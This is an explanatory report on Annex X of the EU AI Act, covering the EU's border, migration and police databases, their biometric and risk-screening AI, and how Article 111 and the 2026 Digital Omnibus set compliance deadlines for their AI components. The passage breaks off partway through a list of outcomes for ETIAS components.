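# Annex X of the EU AI Act: the extended compliance deadline for AI in EU border, migration and police databases

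## What is Annex X, and which databases does it list?

Annex X of the EU AI Act lists the laws governing the European Union's large shared databases on borders, visas, asylum, policing and criminal records. Under Article 111(1), AI systems that form part of those databases have until 31 December 2030 to comply with the Act if they reached the market or entered service before 2 August 2027.

Annex X covers six databases and a set of shared services that link them. EU law calls each of these a large-scale IT system. Most of the people recorded in them are "third-country nationals", the EU's term for citizens of countries outside the Union. An EU agency, eu-LISA, builds and runs the central systems from Tallinn and Strasbourg. National police forces, border guards, consulates and asylum offices enter most of the data and run most of the searches.

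### The vocabulary of the Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI by the risk of its use. It bans a few practices outright and allows high-risk AI systems only if they meet detailed requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Some other systems, such as chatbots, have disclosure duties, and most of the rest have few duties or none. Annex III lists many of the high-risk uses, including a good number of biometric, police and migration uses of the kind that the Annex X databases serve. The bans apply to AI in these databases regardless of the later compliance date in Article 111.

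Most duties fall on either a provider or a deployer. The provider develops an AI system or commissions one, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. If eu-LISA commissions face-matching software and a national border force uses it, eu-LISA would usually be the provider and the border force the deployer, though this depends on the contract and the facts of each case.

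A provider puts a system into service when it supplies the system for first use to the body that will use it, or starts using the system itself, for the intended purpose. This term is important because government software often never goes on sale in the ordinary sense. In this report, an "AI component" is an AI system inside one of the databases, the "cut-off date" is 2 August 2027, and the "extended deadline" is 31 December 2030.

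### The six databases

Police and border guards have used the **Schengen Information System (SIS)** since 1995. It is named after the Schengen area, the group of European countries that have dropped routine checks at their shared borders. SIS holds alerts, in which one country asks the others to act if they come across a particular person or object. In its *2025 Year in Review*, eu-LISA counted 94.6 million alerts, of which 92.6 million concerned objects such as vehicles and identity documents and 2 million concerned people. An officer who runs a passport or number plate through SIS finds out whether another country wants the traveller arrested or refused entry, or the car seized. Authorities made 17.7 billion searches in 2025 and got 365,068 hits on other countries' alerts, about one for every 48,000 searches.

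The **Visa Information System (VIS)** dates from 2011 and covers people who apply for short-stay visas. Consular staff consult it when deciding whether to grant a visa, and border guards use it to check that a traveller is the person who received the visa. It holds about 50 million applications, with fingerprints and facial images. A major upgrade now under way will add long-stay visas and residence permits, and will connect VIS to the two newer border systems so that it can cross-check incoming travellers automatically. eu-LISA schedules the upgrade for 2027 or 2028, so it could arrive before or after the cut-off date.

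**Eurodac** began in 2003 as a fingerprint register for asylum cases. Officials who register an asylum seeker compare the person's fingerprints with those on file. A match can show that the person has already applied in another country or crossed the EU's external border irregularly, which helps determine which member state must examine the claim. At the end of 2025, Eurodac held 7.2 million sets of fingerprints, most of them from asylum seekers. Police may also search it under certain conditions, but they rarely do. Of the 1.1 million sets that national authorities and Europol, the EU's police agency, sent to the system in 2025, eu-LISA counted only 362 as national law-enforcement searches and 741 as Europol searches.

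A new Eurodac replaced the old one on 12 June 2026, the day the EU's Pact on Migration and Asylum came into force. According to eu-LISA, it processes facial images as well as fingerprints, holds more identity data and covers more situations than its predecessor. The 2024 regulation behind it also applies to people whom member states admit through resettlement or temporary protection. Reuters' *EU asylum database malfunctions on migration pact launch day* (2026) reported confirmation from the Dutch immigration service that the system had failed during an update and had not been fully operational even before that. Biometric Update's *Eurodac rollout exposes uneven readiness across EU* described some countries already using the system in border control while others were still finishing their legal and technical work. The new Eurodac is running, but eu-LISA's account of its June board meeting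 (2026) calls the launch a "first phase".

The **Entry/Exit System (EES)** replaces passport stamps. It registers non-EU nationals who come for a short stay (up to 90 days in any 180) and records each entry, exit and refusal of entry, along with a facial image, fingerprints and travel document details. Border guards use it to decide whether a traveller may enter and to check whether someone leaving has overstayed. Police can access it under certain conditions. Airlines, ferry companies and international coach operators must also query it before departure for passengers with single- or double-entry visas, through an interface that does not reveal travel history.

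Sources give different start dates for the EES because it started in stages. Countries began using it on 12 October 2025, and all Schengen countries had deployed it at their external borders by 10 April 2026 (eu-LISA, *Entry/Exit System fully deployed across the EU*, 2026). The European Commission's *A more secure, efficient and convenient way of travelling for non-EU nationals* (2026) gives the same April date for full operation and names Cyprus and Ireland as the exceptions within the EU. Border authorities kept some flexibility in applying the system until September (Agence Europe, *'Entry/Exit system' becomes fully operational in Schengen area*, 2026). *Entry/Exit System (EES) Fully Operational Since 10 April 2026* (Wahl, 2026) cites a Commission count of more than 45 million crossings by the end of March; the total has since passed 145 million. In 2025 the EES was available only 97.13%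 of the time, compared with more than 99.7% for each of SIS, VIS and Eurodac.

The **European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS)** will cover travellers who do not need a visa. Citizens of 59 countries, including the United Kingdom and the United States, will have to fill in an online form and pay €20 for permission to travel to 30 European countries. According to *ETIAS/EES*, published by the EU's border and coast guard agency, Frontex, the purpose is to establish before the journey whether an applicant poses a risk to security or public health, or a risk of illegal immigration. Frontex hosts the ETIAS Central Unit, and each of the 30 countries has its own national unit. The software will compare applications with police and border records and with risk indicators, which are combinations of traits such as age range, nationality and occupation. Carriers will check for a valid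 authorisation before boarding, and border guards will check again later.

ETIAS has no launch date. In March 2026, eu-LISA (2026) still expected it to go live at the end of the year. By July, three people briefed on the matter had told the Financial Times that the agency no longer thought this realistic, according to VisasNews, and Price (2026) wrote of a delay until 2027 in *Travelers Get a Reprieve as Europe Pushes Back Its ETIAS Entry Requirement*. EU authorities then removed "last quarter of 2026" from the official ETIAS website without giving another date, as The Connexion reported in *Delay forecast for EU travel authorisation scheme after website changes*. The Commission, which formally sets the date, told Which? that it had not yet chosen one (*European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*), and Rowland (2026) still reported no announcement on 17 October in *ETIAS*.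 The 2027 date is therefore a press forecast, not an official target.

The usual explanation for the delay is the order of the two projects. *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (Corry, 2026) reports that the EU wants the EES to be stable before it adds ETIAS, and that the EES brought software faults and long queues at major crossing points. A launch in the second half of 2027 could fall after the cut-off date. The AI components of ETIAS might still qualify for the extended deadline, because a supplier may hand software over for first use some time before the public can apply.

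The last of the six databases is **ECRIS-TCN**, short for European Criminal Records Information System, with "TCN" standing for third-country nationals. It will also cover stateless people. Courts and prosecutors will use it to find out which member states hold a conviction record for a given non-EU national. The convictions stay in national registers, so an authority that gets a match then requests the record from the country concerned through ECRIS, the existing system for exchanging records between those registers. The main use is in sentencing, because EU law requires courts to take earlier convictions into account. ECRIS-TCN is still in development. eu-LISA delivered two releases of the software in 2025 and began compliance testing with member states.

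### The services that link them

The annex's seventh heading, interoperability, covers two 2019 regulations that connect the databases. EU institutions built these systems at different times for different purposes, so one person could appear in several of them under different names without any official noticing. The regulations set up four main services to deal with this.

- The **European Search Portal (ESP)** lets an official query several systems at once, including Europol and Interpol databases, as far as that official has the right to see each one.
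- The **Common Identity Repository (CIR)** keeps biographical data on third-country nationals, such as names and dates of birth, in one place.
- The **shared Biometric Matching Service (sBMS)** stores templates, which are numerical summaries of fingerprints and faces, and compares them across the databases.
- The **Multiple-Identity Detector (MID)** looks for different identities linked to the same biometric data.

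If a woman applies for a visa under one name and later claims asylum under another, her fingerprints would match in the sBMS, and the MID would flag the two identities for an official to examine. She may be committing fraud or may have married and changed her name. A fifth service, the Central Repository for Reporting and Statistics, produces anonymised figures and is not used in decisions about individuals.

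These services have started in stages. The sBMS began working for VIS in May 2025 and for the EES in October 2025. The search portal and the identity repository followed on 12 June 2026, together with the new Eurodac. That month, eu-LISA (2026) told ministers that the portal and repository would let authorities search several systems with a single query. The MID did not go live in June.

The table below gives the position in late 2026. The record counts for SIS, VIS and Eurodac are eu-LISA's for 2025.

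| System | Whose data | Status in late 2026 | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIS | Wanted and missing people, people refused entry or under return orders; lost and stolen objects | Operating since 1995 | 94.6 million alerts, 2 million of them on people |
| VIS | Visa applicants | Operating since 2011; revised version due 2027 or 2028 | About 50 million applications |
| Eurodac | Asylum seekers, irregular migrants | New system running since 12 June 2026 | 7.2 million fingerprint sets (old system) |
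| EES | Non-EU short-stay travellers | Fully operational since 10 April 2026 | Over 145 million entries and exits |
| ETIAS | Visa-exempt travellers | Not operating; no official launch date | None yet |
| ECRIS-TCN | Non-EU nationals with convictions in the EU | In development | None yet |
| Interoperability | People in the databases above | sBMS since May 2025; ESP and CIR since June 2026; MID not part of the June launch | No separate count |

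### A list of laws, not of software

Annex X lists twelve regulations rather than individual algorithms, products or suppliers. A piece of face-matching software, for example, qualifies for the extended deadline only if it belongs to a system that one of those regulations established.

The drafting of Annex X complicates the second step for VIS. Article 111(1) applies to systems "established by" the listed acts, but the two acts under the VIS heading are amending regulations from 2021. Regulation (EU) 2021/1134 reformed the system, and Regulation (EU) 2021/1133 set the conditions for its access to other EU databases. The founding VIS regulation, No 767/2008, appears only in the titles of three listed acts that amended it: Regulation 2021/1134, the EES regulation and one of the two interoperability regulations. A very literal argument that the annex therefore names no act that established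 VIS would be weak, because it would leave the heading above the two acts, "Visa Information System", without a purpose.

Annex X does omit the laws behind three eu-LISA systems. The agency already runs e-CODEX, a secure channel for court documents. It is also building a router through which police forces will exchange biometric data under the EU's Prüm II rules, and another that will carry airline passenger data to national authorities. An AI system therefore does not fall within Article 111(1) just because it runs on eu-LISA's infrastructure.

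Annex X also omits Europol's own databases. It mentions the Europol Regulation, No 2016/794, only as a law that other acts amended. The founding VIS regulation appears in the same way, but the annex has a heading for the VIS and none for Europol's systems. An AI tool that Europol runs on its own data would therefore get no extra time under Article 111(1), even though officers can reach some of that data through the European Search Portal, which is on the list.

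## What AI do these databases use, and what is planned?

The Annex X databases currently use AI to compare faces and fingerprints. EU law also provides for software that will screen visa and travel-authorisation applicants against risk indicators. This screening has not started, and its simplest form may not count as AI. Consultants have also studied machine-learning tools that could help officials write the indicators, but their report does not commit anyone to building them.

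### Matching faces and fingerprints

The French biometrics company IDEMIA Public Security led the design of the sBMS with the consultancy Sopra Steria (IDEMIA Public Security, 2025). The Commission expects the sBMS to hold about 400 million templates, according to Identity Week's *EU launches shared biometric matching service to boost security and migration management*. SIS still has its own fingerprint-matching system, which is due to be connected to the sBMS in 2027, according to eu-LISA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026). About 12 million SIS searches used biometrics in 2025, or 0.07% of the total.

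The sBMS first turns each image into a template. According to an internal eu-LISA roadmap (2021), it does this with a convolutional neural network, a kind of machine-learning model suited to images. A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, with one or more for each pixel. The network passes small filters over the grid, and each filter gives a high value where it meets a certain pattern, such as an edge running in one direction. A second layer of filters is applied to the results of the first and detects combinations of edges, such as the corner of an eye. After many layers, the network produces the template, which is a fixed-length list of numbers.

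Engineers set these filters by training the network, not by hand. They usually give it many images of the same people and adjust the filters until two pictures of one person produce similar lists and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. The exact design used in the sBMS is not public. Minutes from eu-LISA's AI working group describe the algorithms, the training data and the test data as the contractor's trade secrets. They also record that the software does not learn from travellers' data while running. Any retraining would happen separately, with tests before the new version went live.

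Neural networks have replaced older methods of face recognition, which relied mainly on mapping landmarks such as the eyes and nose. In fingerprint recognition, they only supplement standard image analysis, which already worked well, and they help most with poor-quality prints.

Once it has two templates, the system calculates a score for how similar they are and reports a match if the score passes a set threshold. It does this for two different purposes:

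- **Verification** compares one person with one record. A traveller presents a passport at the border, and the system checks her face against the template in her own file.
- **Identification** compares one person with many records. An official has a set of fingerprints and no reliable name, and the system searches a whole database and returns a list of possible matches.

Either check can produce a false match, which links two different people, or a false non-match, which fails to link two images of the same person. Raising the threshold makes false matches less common and false non-matches more common.

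### Why the size of the database matters

An error rate that is negligible in verification can be a problem in identification, because a single search involves millions of comparisons. Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every 10 million comparisons. The expected number of false matches is that rate multiplied by the number of records searched. The table assumes that the person is not in the database and that the comparisons are independent.

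| Records searched | Expected false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (verification) | 0.0000001 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 million | 0.1 | About 10% |
| 10 million | 1 | About 63% |
| 100 million | 10 | Over 99.9% |

A search of 10 million records therefore yields one false match on average. An authority that ran 1,000 such searches a day would have to rule out about 1,000 wrong candidates each day.

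*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* sets the accuracy limits for the EES. For a given rate of false matches, it caps the share of genuine matches that the system may miss.

| Check | False-match or false-positive rate | Highest permitted rate of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Verification by fingerprint | 5 in 10,000 | Below 0.5% |
| Verification by face | 5 in 10,000 | Below 1% |
| Identification by fingerprint | 1 in 1,000 | Below 1.5% |
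| Identification by face and fingerprint together | 1 in 1,000 | Below 1% |

The identification limit is far stricter than the verification limit, although its figure is higher. At the verification limit of 5 false matches in 10,000 comparisons, a search of 10 million records would return 5,000 false matches. If the identification limit means one false result per 1,000 searches, as the Decision's prescribed test suggests, a database of that size needs an error rate of roughly one in 10 billion per comparison. The Decision sets no limit for identification by face alone.

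eu-LISA must measure accuracy at least once a month on a sample of real border crossings. To count false positives, the system takes a traveller whose identity it has just verified, leaves her own record out and searches all the others. Any match must then be wrong. To count misses, it runs the search with her record included and checks whether it finds her.

Published results for the sBMS itself are hard to find. eu-LISA's *Independent Evaluation of Biometric Technology in the EU*, a March 2026 policy brief written with the Commission, Europol and Frontex, mentions a one-off test before the EES opened. eu-LISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the software on nearly 500,000 real VIS records, with the approval of the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies' use of personal data. The brief gives no error rates from that test. It acknowledges that the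 EU has no independent testing programme comparable to that of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and that European authorities rely mainly on NIST's results.

Face-recognition accuracy depends heavily on image quality. eu-LISA's 2024 briefing *Biometric Technology* reproduces NIST's figures for the best algorithms, which missed about 1 genuine match in 1,000 when comparing two visa photographs, and 1 in 20 when comparing a visa photograph with a picture from a self-service kiosk. NIST did not test the sBMS or follow the EES rules, so these figures cannot show whether the system meets its limits. The difference is still a reason to report results for airports and land borders separately, since eu-LISA's working group heard that lighting and other conditions are harder to control at road crossings.

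### Risk indicators for travellers

ETIAS and the revised VIS will use a different kind of software, which looks for applicants who resemble groups that officials consider risky. *Automating Authority* (Jones and Lanneau, 2025), a study for the civil-liberties group Statewatch, lists the traits that the software's risk indicators may combine. Both systems can use age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, and job group. ETIAS adds level of education, whereas VIS adds purpose of travel, countries of destination and country of first entry.

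Under the ETIAS regulation, (EU) 2018/1240, officials base the indicators on statistics, such as unusually high rates of overstaying or refusal of entry in a particular group of travellers, and on evidence from member states about security or epidemic risks. Much of this material will come from the anonymised figures in the Central Repository for Reporting and Statistics (CRRS). The Commission specifies the risks, and the ETIAS Central Unit at Frontex translates them into combinations of traits after consulting a board of national, Frontex and Europol representatives. The regulation forbids indicators based solely on age or sex, or based at all on information that reveals characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation.

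Suppose an applicant, Ana, is 23, works in a restaurant and comes from a large city in a visa-exempt country. Suppose also that 9% of recent visitors in her age range, city and job group overstayed, compared with 1% of all visitors, and that the Central Unit has made this combination an indicator.

1. Ana fills in the online form, names Spain as her first destination and pays the fee.
2. The software compares her details with police and border records and with the risk indicators. Had it found nothing, it would have issued the authorisation automatically.
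3. Her age range, city and job group match the indicator, so the software flags the application.
4. Staff at the Central Unit check that her details really do correspond to the indicator. If they do not, the staff remove the flag.
5. If they do, the file goes to Spain's national unit, where an official must assess Ana individually and may ask her for more documents or an interview.
6. The official grants or refuses the authorisation. A refusal must state its grounds, and Ana can appeal against it in Spain.

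The regulation prohibits the national unit from refusing anyone automatically because of an indicator. This safeguard matters because most such flags would point to people who intend to obey the rules. In the invented figures above, 91 of every 100 travellers in Ana's group went home on time. How well the safeguard works depends on how independently the official judges the file. A Dutch participant in eu-LISA's working group warned that people are "easily fooled by AI" and that human supervision is often a formality.

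For VIS, the flag will go to the authorities handling the visa application. They already examine each application individually, so the indicators will add a warning to an existing check. For most ETIAS applicants, by contrast, no official will look at the form unless the software flags it.

### Is a rule written by hand an AI system?

The AI Act applies to this screening only if the software is an "AI system". Article 3 defines that as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Inference is the deciding element here because a recital to the Act excludes systems that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

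The Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system, published in February 2025, place basic data processing outside the Act. One of their examples is a database query that finds all customers who bought a certain product in the past month. A filter that finds all applicants aged 18 to 25 from a certain city with a certain job does much the same thing. The EES calculator that counts how many more days a visitor may stay is also outside the Act.

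However, software that uses hand-written rules can still meet the definition. The guidelines also cover systems that reason from knowledge encoded by human experts, such as older programs for medical diagnosis. If the ETIAS software weighed many factors and drew conclusions that nobody had spelled out in advance, it would look more like one of those programs than like a database query.

Two texts give some support to a broad reading, but neither settles the question. Annex III lists AI that assesses the security, migration or health risk posed by a traveller, but it covers only software that already meets the definition of an AI system. The ETIAS regulation describes its screening rules as an algorithm that enables profiling, but a simple filter can profile people without inferring anything.

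The answer could change if machine learning helped to create the indicators. A tool that searched past records for risky combinations of traits would itself be an AI system. The filter that applied those combinations would be harder to classify, because its rules would no longer have been defined "solely" by people, even if an official approved each one. The guidelines exclude basic data processing only where no learning, reasoning or modelling takes place at any stage of the system's life. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

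On the available evidence, a plain filter that applies rules that officials chose probably falls outside the Act. If so, the extended deadline would not affect it, because the Act's requirements for high-risk AI would not apply to it in 2031 either. Data-protection law and the safeguards in the ETIAS regulation would still apply.

### The 2022 study of machine learning

eu-LISA has wanted to go beyond a plain filter. In its 2021 roadmap, the agency wrote that it intended to use AI to support the ETIAS screening rules, working through the CRRS, and later to do the same for VIS. The plan included a "data lake", a large store of data with machine-learning tools attached. The roadmap quotes the Commission as calling this component necessary for the ETIAS risk analysis, although the legislation did not explicitly mention it.

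Three companies, Unisys Belgium, Unisys Luxembourg and Wavestone, examined the idea for Frontex and eu-LISA in a study finished in November 2022. Jones and Lanneau describe its seven possible uses of AI:

1. Find groups of travellers whose shared traits go with a security, migration or epidemic risk.
2. Look for departures from the patterns in groups already identified, and mark them as suspicious.
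3. Find correlations between risk profiles, so that officials can define the profiles more precisely.
4. Analyse text for keywords that officials could then look for in ETIAS applications.
5. Review indicators already in use and propose changes.
6. Answer questions from applicants and officials through a chatbot.
7. Predict whether a new risk profile is likely to produce hits.

Apart from the chatbot, these tools would mostly help officials to write, test and revise the indicators. According to Jones and Lanneau, the second tool could also mark an individual as suspicious for deviating from "normal" behaviour. The software in Ana's case uses a different method, checking for a fixed combination that officials have already approved.

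The companies wrote that the technology should not forecast the future, but their design included a component named "Produce Predictions". They also wanted the system to learn from sources other than the CRRS, which Jones and Lanneau think the current legislation would not allow.

The study states that it is "a research document" and that its outcome does not mean anyone will use the AI in the way it suggests. It is therefore good evidence of what the agencies were considering in 2022, but not of what ETIAS will contain when it opens.

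### What has changed since the 2021 roadmap

Biometric matching is the most advanced of the roadmap's plans for the databases themselves and is already in use. Risk analysis is well behind schedule. eu-LISA had expected to begin analysing CRRS data for ETIAS around the end of 2022 and to extend AI to VIS in 2023 or 2024, but neither ETIAS nor the revised VIS is running yet.

A third project was a chatbot to answer visa applicants' questions in their own language. Five member states were working on a trial version by February 2022, with a launch planned for 2023. In November 2023, the EU passed a law that provides for a chatbot on its future online visa platform. The law does not require the chatbot to use AI, but it does require other sources of information to remain available. The chatbot will explain the procedure but not assess applications.

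The roadmap also proposed a centre of excellence at eu-LISA to coordinate AI work across EU policing, border and justice agencies. Jones and Lanneau concluded that the agency had apparently dropped the idea. eu-LISA's press office told them the agency was instead preparing an AI strategy to organise its internal oversight of AI projects and ensure they comply with the AI Act. The agency does not appear to have published the strategy.

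eu-LISA's annual report for 2025 records that the agency set up a Technology Committee and named a chief technology officer, whose tasks include choosing technology that meets the requirements of the AI Act and data-protection law. The 2026 policy brief proposes a shared store of biometric test data and an EU platform for evaluating suppliers' algorithms. For most of the databases, the legal basis for using real records in such tests is still unclear.

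## Which AI components have until 31 December 2030 to comply?

An AI component has until 31 December 2030 to comply with the AI Act if it reached the market or entered service before 2 August 2027. Components introduced later have less time or none. In July 2026 the EU changed several related dates but not this rule, and the text no longer makes clear which deadline applies to some components.

### What Article 111(1) requires

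Article 111 of the EU AI Act deals with AI that is already on the market or in use when new duties begin. Its first paragraph covers AI systems that are "components of the large-scale IT systems" established by the Annex X laws. The Act does not define "component" in this sense, but the Annex X laws set out the parts of each database, which helps show what counts. The parts listed in the EES regulation include a central system, an interface in each country, the communication links and a web service. Face-matching software in the central system is plainly a component. Software that a national asylum office buys to help assess claims is probably not a component of Eurodac, even if its users also search Eurodac, because no Annex X law established that software.

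A company must also have placed the component on the market, or its provider must have put it into service, before 2 August 2027. Placing it on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of business. For software that a contractor builds to order for eu-LISA, the relevant date will usually be when it is put into service.

A component that qualifies "shall be brought into compliance" by 31 December 2030. This wording does not specify who must do the work, whereas paragraph 2 of the same article places a similar duty on "providers and deployers". Recital 177, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, indicates that the duty falls on operators, the Act's collective term for providers, deployers and others in the supply chain.

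Paragraph 1 applies to AI components of any risk level, but the extra time matters mainly for high-risk ones, which are subject to most of the duties. Annex III excludes biometric software from the high-risk category if its sole purpose is verification. The sBMS also carries out identification, so that exclusion would not cover it as a whole.

The extended deadline does not delay the bans in Article 5, most of which have applied since 2 February 2025. One that already applies forbids AI that predicts, purely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. Operators of a database component that did this could not wait until 2030 to stop using it.

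Paragraph 1 also contains a separate duty with no cut-off date. Anyone who evaluates one of the databases under its founding law must take the Act's requirements into account, and so must EU lawmakers when they replace or amend that law. The EES regulation calls for an overall evaluation three years after the system starts, which points to late 2028, about two years before the extended deadline. That evaluation could draw early attention to a component's shortcomings, but it could not make its operators fix them before the end of 2030, because "taken into account" is much weaker than "brought into compliance".

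Recital 177 justifies lenient treatment of older AI systems in general on grounds of legal certainty, time for operators to adapt and continuity of use. It makes an exception "in light of public accountability" for database components and for high-risk systems used by public authorities, whose operators must eventually comply even if they change nothing. The recital does not explain why the deadline for database components is 2030, or why it is later than the one for public authorities' other systems.

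### How an exemption became a deadline

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021, published on EUR-Lex, set no deadline for these components to comply (the rule was then Article 83, and the databases were listed in Annex IX). The Act would not have applied to components placed on the market or put into service before a cutoff 12 months after its general date of application. They would have lost this exemption only if a change in the database's own legislation led to a significant change in their design or purpose. A supplier could therefore have redesigned the software for technical reasons without bringing it under the Act. The EU's data protection authorities objected to the exemption that same year.

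Members of the European Parliament replaced the exemption with a deadline. Draft compromise amendments from October 2022, *AI Act* (2022), would have given operators two years to comply after the Act entered into force. According to the draft, this change came from amendments by the liberal Renew group, The Left and the Greens. The idea of considering the Act whenever the database laws are replaced or amended also came from a Renew amendment, and it remains in the final article.

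By the time Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, it had lengthened the period to four years, but only components introduced before the Act entered into force would have qualified. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, so the deadline would have been August 2028. The sBMS would not have qualified, because it began working in May 2025, nine months after the cut-off. Parliament wanted other high-risk systems for public authorities to comply within two years of entry into force.

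The Council, which represents national governments, appears to have kept the Commission's exemption in its December 2022 position. The Council and Parliament reached a provisional agreement a year later. In Algolia's *AI Act*, an unofficial copy of that agreement, the cut-off is still the Commission's proposed 12 months after the general date of application, and components must comply "by end of 2030".

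Parliament therefore got its principle that every component must eventually comply, but on much looser terms than it had asked for. The cut-off is three years later than in Parliament's version, and the deadline is almost two and a half years later. The final text also dropped the reference to significant changes from the paragraph on databases, but kept one in the paragraph on other high-risk systems.

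### What the Digital Omnibus moved

The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. Its main change for the databases was to postpone the rules on high-risk AI. It moved the start date for the high-risk uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards, guidance and many national enforcement authorities were not ready in time.

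The Omnibus also rewrote Article 111(2), which covers older high-risk systems outside the Annex X rule. These systems come under the Act only if their design changes significantly after a cutoff date, which used to be 2 August 2026. The cutoff is now the date when Chapter III, on high-risk AI, begins to apply. Some parts of Chapter III began to apply earlier than others, so the new wording is imprecise, but the sensible reading for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027.

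A company may keep using an older high-risk system indefinitely as long as nobody significantly changes its design. If the system is intended for public authorities, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Annex X components have about five months longer.

Article 111(1) did not change. The consolidated law in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* still has the original cut-off and deadline.

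| | Before the Omnibus | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III high-risk rules begin | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Cut-off for Annex X components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 |
| Cut-off for other high-risk systems under Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Deadline for qualifying Annex X components | 31 December 2030 | 31 December 2030 |
| Deadline for other older high-risk systems for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |

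The cut-off for the databases originally fell a year after the high-risk rules were due to begin. eu-LISA could therefore have introduced a component in early 2027, when similar software elsewhere would already have had to comply, and still had until the end of 2030. The rules were then delayed and now begin four months after the cut-off, which removes that advantage. The delay also shortened the period in which newly introduced AI must comply but older components need not, from four years and five months to about three years and one month.

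It is unclear whether lawmakers intended this. The Omnibus explains the change to paragraph 2 but gives no reason for leaving paragraph 1 as it was. The Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a note dated 17 April, lists five political issues for the next round of talks. Only one, the new paragraph 4 on labelling AI-generated content, concerned Article 111. Lawmakers may have overlooked the database cut-off or seen no reason to give these systems still more time, but the fixed date in the law applies either way.

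### Four examples

The table shows how the rules apply to four high-risk components of an Annex X database, all intended for public authorities, assuming that no company had placed the software on the market before the date shown.

| Component | When it must comply | Status of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| In service in 2026, never redesigned | 31 December 2030 | Text of Article 111(1) |
| First used in October 2027 | Probably 2 August 2030 | Interpretation of Article 111(2) |
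| First used in January 2028 | From the first day of use | Text of Articles 111 and 113 |
| In service in 2026, redesigned in 2029 | On redesign or by 31 December 2030 | Unclear |

The shared Biometric Matching Service (sBMS) was already in service in 2026. Its planned connection to the Schengen Information System (SIS) should not affect its deadline, because the 2019 interoperability regulations provided for it to serve several databases from the start. This is an interpretation, and the answer could change if the connection required a major redesign.

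The 2 August 2030 deadline in Article 111(2) does not apply to AI components of the databases. It applies "in any case" to high-risk systems intended for public authorities, a group that, read literally, could include the databases. But Recital 177 sets separate dates, the end of 2030 for database components and 2 August 2030 for other high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

A component first used in October 2027 misses the August cut-off but arrives before the high-risk rules begin in December. Article 111(2) covers older high-risk systems "other than the systems referred to in paragraph 1". If that exception covers only components that meet the August cut-off, the October component falls under paragraph 2 and must comply by 2 August 2030. If it covers every component of an Annex X database, whatever its date, neither paragraph gives the October component extra time, and it must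 comply from 2 December 2027.

2 August 2030 is the better answer. Paragraph 1 describes its systems partly by when they arrived, so a component that arrived too late is not one of them. The other reading would also treat a database component more harshly than any other public-authority system of the same age, and neither the Act nor the Omnibus gives a reason for that. The result is still odd, because the component's operators must comply five months sooner than those of a component that entered service in 2026. They would have to comply even earlier if they significantly changed its design after 2 December 2027.

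This problem did not exist under the original dates, because any component that missed the database cut-off had also missed the one for other systems. The Omnibus created a four-month window, from 2 August to 1 December 2027, in which a component can miss the database cut-off but still meet the one for other systems.

If a component is first used in January 2028, after both cut-offs, the high-risk rules will already apply, and its provider and deployer must comply from the start.

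Standard products may be able to avoid this restriction. Recital 39 of the Omnibus explains that the relevant date under Article 111(2) is when the first unit of a "type and model" reached the market or entered service. If a company sold a fingerprint-matching product to a national police force in 2026, and eu-LISA installed the same product unchanged in January 2028, the company could argue that it is an older system with a deadline of 2 August 2030. The argument would be weaker if the company had to adapt the software heavily for the database. The recital's explanation covers only paragraph 2, so it does not directly support a claim to the later deadline in paragraph 1.

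Article 111(1) has no rule on significant changes, so one could conclude that a component in service in 2026 keeps its deadline however it is later changed, even if it is redesigned in 2029. The drafting history gives this view some support, because the Commission's proposal had such a rule for databases and the final text does not.

But a redesigned component may no longer be the same AI system. Under Recital 128 of the Act, a high-risk system counts as new if a change may affect its compliance or if its intended purpose changes. On that basis, the redesigned component would be a system introduced in 2029 and would have to comply immediately. The case is strongest where eu-LISA replaces the whole matching program with one from another supplier, because the old component is then gone and its deadline should not pass to the replacement. Routine maintenance should not affect the deadline. The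 status of a substantial upgrade to the same program is less clear, and only the Court of Justice could settle it.

### What the ETIAS delay means for the cut-off date

Under the European Commission's earlier timetable, ETIAS would have opened at least seven months before the cut-off. On the official website, the EU now promises only an announcement "several months prior to the launch", according to The Connexion. If the EU has announced nothing by late spring 2027, ETIAS is unlikely to open to the public before the cut-off.

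The AI components of ETIAS would not automatically lose their extended deadline as a result. The relevant date is almost certainly the component's own, although this too is an interpretation. In Article 111(1), the phrase about being placed on the market or put into service could grammatically describe either the AI systems or the databases. But the Act defines both terms for AI systems, not databases, and the article's title also refers to AI systems.

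A new component therefore does not get the later deadline just because it is added to an old database. SIS has operated since 1995, but a high-risk AI tool that eu-LISA first added to it in 2028 would normally have to comply at once.

It is hard to say whether an ETIAS component meets the cut-off if eu-LISA has finished the software but the system is not yet open. The answer depends on the Act's definition of putting into service, which refers to supply "for first use". If eu-LISA handed over an approved, working component to Frontex in June 2027 and the first real application came in November, there would be a good argument that the component had met the cut-off, because the supply was complete in June.

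A delivery for testing is different, because the Act generally does not apply to testing before a system reaches the market or enters service (see the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If Frontex received the software in June only to test it on invented applications, and eu-LISA approved it for real use in September, September would be the more convincing date.

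The possible outcomes for a high-risk ETIAS component are as follows, assuming again that no company had already placed it on the market:

- If eu-LISA supplies it for real use before 2 August 2027, its operators have until 31 December 2030, even if ETIAS opens later.
- If eu-LISA supplies it between 2 August and 1 December 2027, they probably have until 2 August 2030.
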